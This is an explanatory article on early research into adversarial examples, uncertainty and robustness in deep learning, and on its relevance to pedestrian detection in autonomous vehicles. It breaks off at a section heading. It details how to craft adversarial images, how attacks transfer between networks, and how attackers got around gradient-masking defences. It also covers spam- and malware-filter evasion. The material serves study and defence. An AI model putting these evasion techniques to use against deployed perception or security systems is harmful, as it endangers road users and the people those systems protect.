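# The early papers on robustness and uncertainty in deep learning, and their influence on safe perception for autonomous vehicles

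## What does a perception network do in a vehicle, and how can it fail?

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data, such as camera images, into a description of what is around a vehicle. Driverless taxis and the automatic emergency brakes in many ordinary cars depend on such networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers collect images in which people have marked the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's output mostly matches the marks, so nobody writes rules for recognising a person. "Deep" learning refers to the function's many layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before.

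Between 2013 and 2019, a small group of papers exposed weaknesses in these functions. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice could change a network's output. The network's confidence scores were often wrong, and methods for estimating its uncertainty gave only rough results. Most of these papers tested networks that assign a single label to a photograph rather than networks built for driving, but engineers working on vehicles took up the same problems. In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) listed nine concerns about perception networks for the car-parts supplier Bosch, including brittleness and unreliable confidence.

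### From camera image to brakes

A car is driving through a town at dusk, and a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb. The car's camera produces a grid of numbers many times a second. A detector, which is one kind of perception network, outputs a box around each object, with a class ("pedestrian", "car") and a score. A segmentation network gives every pixel a class, which also shows where the road surface ends. Tracking software links the boxes from one frame to the next and estimates the pedestrian's speed and direction.

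Other sensors supply what a camera lacks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each type of sensor contributes in the company's driverless cars. Lidar, which times the return of laser pulses, gives three-dimensional shape. Cameras give the colour of a traffic light and the wording of a sign. Radar gives speed, and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. Fusion software combines all this into one model of the surroundings, typically a list of objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) sorts the errors in such lists by type. The software may underestimate a road user's speed, miss the road user altogether, or label a pedestrian as a cyclist.

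*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical arrangement, in which a prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds. A planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

A small system shows the chain more concretely. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator, in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian on the road. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents its steps:

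1. The radar detects an object, and the software calculates the time to collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera image goes to a detector, which returns "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian".
3. If the answer is "pedestrian", a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of hand-written rules tests whether the result is physically plausible (pedestrians do not fly).
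5. If the combined confidence passes a threshold, the car brakes.

If the detector misses a pedestrian at step 2, the sequence ends. The later checks, which guard against unnecessary braking, never run for that pedestrian.

Recent systems separate these modules less clearly. Waymo has replaced many specialised networks with a few large ones, and researchers now often train perception and planning together, an approach known as end-to-end driving. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many influential end-to-end systems still keep structured representations of the scene. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a single component that fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time and still outputs objects, and a separate layer that checks every path the driving model proposes. So it still makes sense to ask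 how perception fails, even in systems without a separate perception module.

### How a classifier produces an answer

The simplest perception network is a classifier, which assigns one label to a whole image. Its last layer outputs a raw score, or logit, for each class. Suppose that the classes are "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "empty road", and that the image of the kerb at dusk yields logits of 3, 1 and 0. The softmax formula turns logits z into positive numbers p that add up to 1:

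pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here the result is about 0.84 for "pedestrian", 0.11 for "cyclist" and 0.04 for "empty road". The network's answer is the class with the largest value, "pedestrian", and its confidence is that value, about 84%.

Softmax only compares the listed classes with one another. An image of something not on the list, such as a horse, still gets three numbers that add up to 1. For this reason, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) warns against reading a softmax value as the probability that the answer is right.

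Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the value that the network gave to the correct class:

L = −log p(correct class)

If the image shows a pedestrian, the loss is −log 0.84, or about 0.17. If it showed a cyclist, the loss would be about 2.2. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The backpropagation algorithm computes these slopes from the last layer backwards. The slope with respect to each logit is the softmax value for that class, minus 1 if the class is correct. Training moves each weight a small step against its slope and repeats this over a very large number of images.

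The same calculation can run one stage further back, to the pixels. This gives the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL, which measures how the loss would respond to a slight change in each pixel. For a small change δ to the image x,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL

Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss on a fixed set of images, but an attacker can raise the loss by changing an image while the weights stay fixed.

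The loss also helps explain why networks tend towards overconfidence. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht) points out that training labels put all the probability on one class, so the loss approaches zero only as confidence approaches 100%. Doubling the three logits above to 6, 2 and 0 leaves the answer unchanged but raises the confidence from 84% to 98% and cuts the loss from 0.17 to 0.02. Training therefore rewards larger logits even after the network has the right answer.

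A detector makes many such classifications in a single image and must also place a box around each object, while a segmentation network classifies every pixel. Most of the early papers tested plain classifiers, so applying their results to vehicles requires some argument.

### Four failures, one pedestrian

Suppose the car's network misses the pedestrian at dusk. The miss could be any of four kinds of failure, or more than one at once.

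Someone may have caused the failure on purpose. A printed pattern near the crossing, designed using the input gradient, could change the network's output from "pedestrian" to "empty road". Willers and colleagues consider such patches a particular worry for cars because the attacker only has to alter the street, not break into the vehicle's computer. The papers on adversarial examples, the first of which appeared in 2013, cover how to make such inputs and how to train networks that resist them.

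The dusk itself could also have caused the failure, without anyone intending it. If most of the training images came from daytime drives, the network is working under distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it receives in use. Abrecht and colleagues separate two sources of this shift. The world can change after the data is collected. For example, electric scooters appeared on the streets after many datasets were complete, and a detector trained on those datasets would generally label the rider as a pedestrian. The data can also differ from the start, because the cars on sale use a different camera from the one that recorded the training images, or because the developers trained on synthetic images. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) adds the case of a sensor that has slipped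 out of alignment. One group of early papers measured how far accuracy falls under blur, noise and bad weather. Another proposed methods for recognising inputs unlike anything in the training data, which is known as out-of-distribution detection.

A third possibility is that the network wrongly assigned 97% confidence to "empty road". At 40%, the same error might do little harm, since the car could slow down or give more weight to its radar. At 97%, the car may trust the camera over a correct radar reading. Early papers on calibration, including Guo et al. (2017), studied how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy and how to correct any mismatch.

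The last failure, confidence that doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, is easy to confuse with overconfidence. Imagine a network that reports 70% confidence for every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is correct on average but useless for finding mistakes, because every answer has the same score. A safety engineer wants a signal that differs between right and wrong answers, so that a threshold can catch most of the errors. Aravantinos and Schlicht would judge an uncertainty estimate only by how many faults it catches and how many it lets through. The early papers on uncertainty estimation, by Gal and Ghahramani in 2016 and by Kendall and Gal in 2017, tried to provide such a signal. Missed pedestrians are even harder to catch this way, because a detector that outputs no box usually gives no score to check.

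The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating a failure much like this last one in Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. The system includes software meant to detect when the cameras can no longer provide a usable picture. NHTSA's summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists nine incidents, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage in March 2026 because of a concern, not a proven defect. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) reported that the inquiry was continuing and covered about 3.2 million vehicles.

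### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Developers usually evaluate a network on a test set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training. A high score is evidence that the network works, but weaker evidence than it seems. Video frames recorded a moment apart are nearly identical, so if some are in the training set and others are in the test set, the score will be too high. Even without this overlap, a test set represents only the conditions it was recorded in.

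Rare cases have little effect on average accuracy. If 100 of 100,000 test images show a wheelchair user at dusk, a network that fails on all of them loses only a tenth of a percentage point. Adding more such images helps to expose the weakness, but Willers and colleagues note that the test set then no longer represents real traffic, so its average no longer estimates performance there. It is also hard to know which scenes to add, because a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be unusual for the network, whose behaviour depends on pixel values.

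Some errors are also more dangerous than others. Standard scores count a missed pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front of the bumper, although at 30 km/h the distant one hardly matters. This can make a detector look worse than it is. Similarly, the usual loss function treats mistaking a bus for a truck the same as mistaking a person for road. False alarms are dangerous too. SMIRK's developers rated a missed pedestrian as the more severe hazard, but judged unnecessary braking far harder for a driver to counteract, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system has missed but can do almost nothing about a car that brakes by itself. A driverless car has no driver to brake for the missed pedestrian, so that part of the reasoning no longer applies.

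The danger of missed detections also depends on how they are spread over time. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames per second and misses pedestrians in 7% of frames. If the misses are independent, five in a row will happen about once in 600,000 tries, and tracking software can bridge the single gaps. If the misses share a cause, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, the same average rate could mean, in the worst case, that 7% of pedestrians stay undetected for as long as the cause lasts. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector miss a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. Five frames last half a second, in which a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h travels nearly ten metres.

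A label that keeps changing can be as dangerous as a missing one. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found from the software's records that radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and never became "pedestrian". Each change made the software discard her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in that delay out of concern about false alarms.

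Perception was one factor in that crash. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone, and it also faulted Uber's safety management. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its tracking history when its label changes.

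## How was it found that tiny changes to an image fool a network?

In 2013, researchers from Google, New York University and the University of Montreal were studying what neural networks learn. One way to find out is to take a photograph that a network classifies correctly and look for the smallest change that produces a different answer. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group expected to see changes to the background or the object's shape, and was surprised that the altered photographs looked just like the originals. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the result and called the altered images "adversarial examples".

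### The search for the smallest change

Take an image x, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a wrong label l. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the change r that solves this problem:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and 0 ≤ x + r ≤ 1

Here f is the label that the network outputs, and ‖r‖₂ is the length of r, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is out of reach for a deep network, so they minimised a substitute:

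c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the network's prediction moves towards the wrong label l. The researchers used a standard optimisation routine to follow the gradient with respect to the pixels, and varied c to find a small change that still produced l.

They tried this on three kinds of network. Several small ones classified MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. AlexNet sorted ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. The third had about a billion weights and had learned from some 10 million images taken from YouTube, and the researchers added a classifier on top that recognised cars. They found an adversarial example close to the original for every image they tried on every network. In one set of randomly chosen photographs, AlexNet labelled every altered version "ostrich". The average change to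 AlexNet's images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

Random changes did far less damage. The researchers added noise to the digits with a standard deviation of 1, which is as large as the whole range from black to white and about 16 times the size of the adversarial changes. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, compared with none of the adversarial digits. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and a random direction is almost always harmless.

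Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny "pockets", so improbable that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet so densely spread that one lies near virtually every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could amplify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights ranged from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying them gives a limit of roughly 800,000 for the whole network. That is too high to rule out adversarial examples, but it doesn't show that they exist.

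### Transfer from one network to another

Szegedy and colleagues found that some images altered to fool one network also fooled others, though they had expected each network to have its own weak spots, left by accidents of its training. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units also fooled a network with two layers of 100 units 20% of the time, and those made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Larger random noise caused no errors in either network.

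These networks had all learned from the same images, so the researchers ran a stricter test. They split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. Networks A and B had layers of different sizes and learned from the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but learned from the second half. The table shows the share of test digits each network got wrong.

| Change to the test digits | A (the target) | B (same images, other layer sizes) | C (other images, same layer sizes) |
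|---|---|---|---|
| Made to fool A, average size 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Random noise, size 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Made to fool A, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise, size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the changes rarely fooled network C, which already misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. Enlarged changes fooled it 43% of the time, while noise of the same size had almost no effect. Two networks with no training images in common therefore shared some weaknesses.

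Transfer makes the discovery more of a security problem, because an attacker who cannot look inside a network can train a substitute, make adversarial examples for it, and hope that some of them also fool the real one. Keeping the weights of a car's perception network secret therefore gives less protection than one might expect.

### The linear explanation

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. They rejected the idea of pockets. The 2013 experiments had already produced adversarial examples for linear classifiers, which are too simple to have pockets.

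Consider a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the input x changes by η, the output becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

Suppose no pixel may change by more than ε, the perturbation budget. To raise the output as far as possible, an attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. The perturbation is therefore η = ε sign(w). Each change raises the output, and with n pixels and an average weight size of m, the total increase is ε·m·n. This increase grows with the number of pixels, even though ε stays the same.

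A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007 for a photograph, because this corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, on the scale used by their network. If the average weight has size 0.01, the shift is

150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01 ≈ 10.5

With random signs, most of the contributions cancel out. The typical shift then grows only with the square root of n:

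√150,528 × 0.007 × 0.01 ≈ 0.03

In the earlier example of the pedestrian at dusk, the logit for "pedestrian" was 2 higher than the logit for "cyclist". A shift of 10.5 would easily reverse that order, but a shift of 0.03 would not, which is also why random noise is harmless. The weight size of 0.01 is only an illustration. Units with more inputs often have smaller weights, and the shift then grows more slowly than the number of pixels.

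A deep network as a whole is not linear, but engineers build networks largely from linear or nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore used the linear approximation of the loss given earlier, in which the gradient ∇ₓL plays the part of the weights. If each pixel may change by at most ε, the change δ that raises this approximate loss the most is

δ = ε sign(∇ₓL)

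The fast gradient sign method, named by Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts each pixel by ε in the direction that the gradient predicts will raise the network's loss. The predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The method needs only one backward pass through the network, whereas the 2013 method ran a long search for each image. It also fixes the size of the change in advance instead of looking for the smallest one that works.

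The method was crude but worked well. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, a deep network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong answers. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is easy to see, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε = 0.1 produced an error rate of 87%. Because confidence in the wrong answers was so high, discarding low-confidence answers would catch few of the mistakes.

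The speed of the fast gradient sign method also made a defence practical, known as adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on a loss that counted the original digits and adversarial versions equally, with the adversarial versions made against the network's current weights. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Training with random noise of the same size hardly helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90%. All these figures are for the fast gradient sign method, and researchers soon had stronger attacks.

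The linear view also offers an explanation of transfer. If a change fools a network because of its direction, adversarial examples fill broad regions of the space of images, and two networks that have learned similar weights will share many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by comparing the wrong labels that different models gave to adversarial digits. When their deep network and a linear classifier were both wrong, they gave the same label 84.6% of the time. The deep network agreed less often, 54.3% of the time, with an RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern. The researchers concluded that linear behaviour explains much of transfer, but not all of it.

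They also tested the explanation that adversarial examples exploit the quirks of individual networks. Combining many networks should then cancel those quirks out, but twelve networks voting together still misclassified 91.1% of the examples. The RBF network had an average confidence of only 1.2% in its mistakes, which fits the idea that linearity produces confident errors. However, RBF networks are poor at recognising varied images, and the more powerful versions the researchers tried were hard to train.

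### Who found it first?

Biggio and Roli trace this field to 2004, not to the deep learning papers with which it is commonly believed to have begun. That year Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, studied how spammers could get past email filters. A linear spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights in a message. A spammer can misspell words that count against the message and insert words that count in its favour, starting with the largest weights so that the text stays readable. This reasoning is close to the linear explanation, except that the spammer makes a few large changes and the attacker on images makes many small ones.

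By 2010, security researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and they were working on defences. Many hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be safer. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov tested a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded for only 0.025% of the files. Biggio and Roli think this attack was suited to linear classifiers and too simple for this detector.

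The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked nonlinear classifiers by following the gradient. Let g(x) be a classifier's score for "malicious". Their attacker solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance from the original sample x⁰. In a demonstration on MNIST, they altered a "3" until a linear classifier took it for a "7". Their main test used PDF files, and it allowed the attacker only to add keywords, because deleting content could break the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector. The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker had no access to the detector and used a substitute trained on just 100 files.

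Neural networks with one hidden layer seemed harder to evade, largely because of a weakness in the attack. For many malicious files the gradient was close to zero, so the attack's search stopped almost at once. Biggio and colleagues kept the search going by adding a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones.

Szegedy and colleagues' new finding was that large networks for recognising photographs fail under changes too small to see, and do so for every image tried. Earlier work had already used gradient-based attacks on nonlinear classifiers, altered digits and substitute models. Biggio and colleagues had trained their substitutes on different data but used the same type of classifier as the target. Szegedy and colleagues extended the transfer results by also varying the architecture.

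The two groups were asking different questions, and Biggio and Roli describe a parallel discovery. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand networks, so they looked for the smallest change that would fool one. An attacker doesn't need the smallest change and would rather cause a confident mistake within whatever limits apply. Biggio and Roli consider the attacker's goal a better basis for testing security, and the fast gradient sign method, which sets a fixed limit on the size of the change, is closer to their approach. Both men co-wrote the 2013 evasion paper, so they have a stake in the dispute, but others accept their dates. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) follows them in placing the earlier work in spam filtering, though it also calls the paper by Szegedy and colleagues seminal.

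### Why do adversarial examples exist?

Goodfellow and colleagues' argument shows that a linear classifier with many inputs can be vulnerable, but not that deep networks fail for the same reason. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested whether they do in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. Many networks use units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network is made of linear pieces, and its slope can change wherever two pieces meet. If an image and its adversarial version lay on the same piece, the linear approximation between them would be exact.

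Sotoudeh and Thakur developed a way to find every boundary between a network's linear pieces along a straight line between two images. The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many pieces. In one set of tests it typically crossed 1.36 times as many as a line in a random direction, although for about a quarter of the images it crossed no more. The slopes of the pieces also varied widely, with the gradient along the line differing from its starting value by more than 250% on average. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces for the same change in input, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ordinary networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

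These measurements are strong evidence against the strict version of the linear explanation, but they are compatible with a looser one. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and often succeeds in a single step, so the starting gradient must have a useful sign for enough pixels, even where it gives a very poor estimate of the size of the effect.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the object looks. For a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

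E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

E stands for the average over the data. A useful feature is robust if it still agrees with the label after the worst change that an attacker may make:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some features are real patterns that help to predict the class of an ordinary image, but they are not robust, because a slight change to the image can reverse them. Training to maximise accuracy does not distinguish these features from robust ones, so a network will use both.

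The researchers tested this with a training set in which every label looked wrong. They altered ordinary CIFAR-10 images slightly so that a standard network misclassified them, then relabelled each image with the network's wrong answer. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat", though a person could see nothing cat-like in it. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels, where random guessing would score 10%.

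The new network got 63.3% right when the researchers had picked the wrong classes at random. In another version, they labelled every dog "cat" and gave every other class its own fixed wrong label. A network that relied on visible shapes should then have done very badly, because the shapes consistently indicated the wrong class. The network trained on this version scored 43.7%, compared with 95.3% for one trained normally. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify objects in unaltered photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the view that adversarial examples are mere accidents of training.

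This gives another explanation of transfer, since networks trained on similar data will find the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the relabelled images. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that learned most from these images.

Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that fragile features do not fully explain adversarial examples. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer between networks, and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label experiment could come from robust features that had leaked into the altered images.

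It is also unclear how much of these patterns people can perceive. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed, at well above chance, the labels that computers would give to adversarial images. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged the changes that 270 networks produced for the same image. The change from a single network looks like noise, but the averages showed recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged changes picked the right class out of 20 about 81% of the time. The shapes were mostly faint negatives of the object in the photograph, which suggests that attacks also weaken features that people use.

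Researchers still don't agree on why tiny changes fool networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. The features must then overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. Few features are active on normal images, so this interference stays small. An attacker can slightly activate many features whose interference adds up on the same target, much as small pixel changes add up in the linear explanation.

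Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition, the overlap between features that share units, makes networks vulnerable to adversarial changes. They used toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units. More overlap generally made these networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. They could not control superposition directly in a real image classifier, so they had only indirect signs that the more robust versions had less of it.

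Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) made the prediction more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In an artificial task, they calculated the most damaging change from how the features overlapped, and attacks found by following the gradient pointed in almost the same direction. As the arrangement of features in different networks became more alike, the rate at which attacks transferred between them rose from 5% to 98%. They found similar patterns in image classifiers, mainly ones to which they had added an artificially narrow layer. They concluded that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but is not the only possible cause, so the fragile features described by Ilyas and colleagues could also be a cause.

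In March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli gave a geometric account in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started with images of random noise and adjusted each one along the gradient until a network assigned it to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They then estimated how many independent directions these images varied in. CIFAR-10 images consist of 3,072 numbers, and the estimate for a standard network was about 3,060, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of one class. On this account, the images that a network confidently classifies as "cat" extend in nearly every possible direction, so any photograph of a dog has some of them close by.

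Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had lower estimates, as the account predicts, but it is less clear whether high estimates cause fragility or result from it. A small adjustment to noise is enough to make a fragile network confidently classify it as a cat. The resulting images keep most of the noise's variation, so the high estimate may partly result from the fragility. Even the most robust networks in the comparison had estimates of around 250, far above the figure for real photographs.

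## Can a network be trained to resist such changes?

The adversarial training that Goodfellow and colleagues used gave only narrow protection. The fast gradient sign method tests a single point near each image, so a network can learn to handle that point and remain vulnerable to others nearby. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained networks this way with a large perturbation budget and found that the networks had no resistance to an attack that took several smaller steps. They therefore defined what a resistant network should achieve before looking for a way to train one.

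### Training against the worst allowed change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues wanted the average loss to stay low even after an attacker had changed each image in the worst way the budget allows:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, E is the average over the data, and S is the set of allowed changes. In the main experiments, S contained every change that shifts no pixel by more than ε. The attacker looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, which is the maximum inside the brackets, and the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the minimum outside. If training brought the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed change could fool the network, whatever attack produced it.

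That guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which is out of reach for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step on a smaller scale:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The procedure has four steps:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient there and shift every pixel by α in the direction that raises the loss.
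3. If a pixel has moved further than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection, written Π.
4. Repeat from the new point.

For CIFAR-10, training used an ε of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale, an α of 2, and seven steps per image. A pixel with an original value of 100 could then end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it started at 103 and the gradient kept pointing upwards, it would move to 105, then 107, then stop at 108. Recomputing the gradient at each step matters because the slope of a deep network can change a great deal over a short distance. Training then adjusts the weights in the usual way, but on the altered images.

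The method works only if PGD comes close to the true maximum. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different altered images, but the losses there were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, so a network resistant to PGD would resist all such attacks. The experiments support the conjecture but don't prove it, because the searches could have missed a far more damaging change.

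On CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly. The same design scored 87.3% after adversarial training. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. The twenty-step attack thus changed the answer for nearly half of the images that the network normally got right. Mądry and colleagues called this result significant but "far from satisfactory". Their network for handwritten digits did much better, keeping 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

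The size of the network also mattered. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the training images of different classes, while a resistant one has to separate the whole region of allowed changes around each image, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label, though they could learn the task from unaltered images. Larger networks reached a lower loss under attack.

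### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences appeared in these years, and most failed under closer testing. One of the most promising was defensive distillation, by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. It trains a network with its logits divided by a large constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A second network of the same design then learns to reproduce the first one's softmax outputs, with its own logits divided by the same constant. The second network is then used without this division. Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

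The same month, Carlini and Wagner's *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) showed that the protection was a side effect of the arithmetic. Training with the division makes the logits about T times larger. Suppose T is 100 and the logits for the pedestrian at dusk grow from 3, 1 and 0 to 300, 100 and 0. The softmax value for "cyclist" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit arithmetic, while the value for "pedestrian" rounds to one. The slope of the loss with respect to every logit is therefore zero. The gradient gives an attack no direction in which to change the image, even though a small change could still reverse the order of the logits.

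Carlini and Wagner made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the logits before computing the softmax, and it then succeeded on 96.4% of the digits they tried. In a longer paper the next month, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced three stronger attacks, which succeeded against distilled networks every time. They also broke the defence without using its gradient, by making high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary network and transferring them to the distilled one. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in their review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, that defensive distillation was the leading defence for less than a year.

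The problem turned out to be common. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine methods from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. The methods' developers had claimed, without formal proof, that they resisted an attacker who knows the network's weights. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for a design that leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. One of the seven was a way of detecting adversarial examples that its developers had not proposed as a defence, so the count slightly overstates the number of failed defences.

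The defences hid the gradient in different ways, and an attacker can get around each of them. Some added a step with no usable slope, such as rounding the pixel values. The attacker can keep that step when running the network and replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. Others changed the image at random before classifying it, which made any single gradient misleading. Averaging the gradient over many random draws gives a useful one. A few passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient became extremely small or extremely large. The attacker can approximate the chain or restate the problem to avoid it.

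One of the randomised defences resized and padded each image at random. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered a more thorough one computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran such an attack, averaging over the random changes, and reduced accuracy to zero. Another defence, thermometer encoding, replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had not learned to resist strong attacks because its developers had trained it against a weak one.

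The two methods that did not hide the gradient both used adversarial training. The network from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, in line with their own figure. The other kept 15% accuracy under about half the perturbation budget, which also matched its developers' modest claim.

A failed attack is weak evidence of safety, because a defender has to show that no other attack would work. Athalye and colleagues therefore ask developers to state exactly what the attacker knows and may change, and then to attack their own finished defence with a method designed for it. They also describe results to expect from a sound test, and treat departures from them as warning signs of a hidden gradient. An attack with many steps should do better than one with a single step, and knowing the weights should help the attacker. An attack with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed, because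 it could replace the image entirely. If any of these expectations is not met, the attack is probably faulty and the network may be as fragile as before.

### Guarantees that do not depend on an attack

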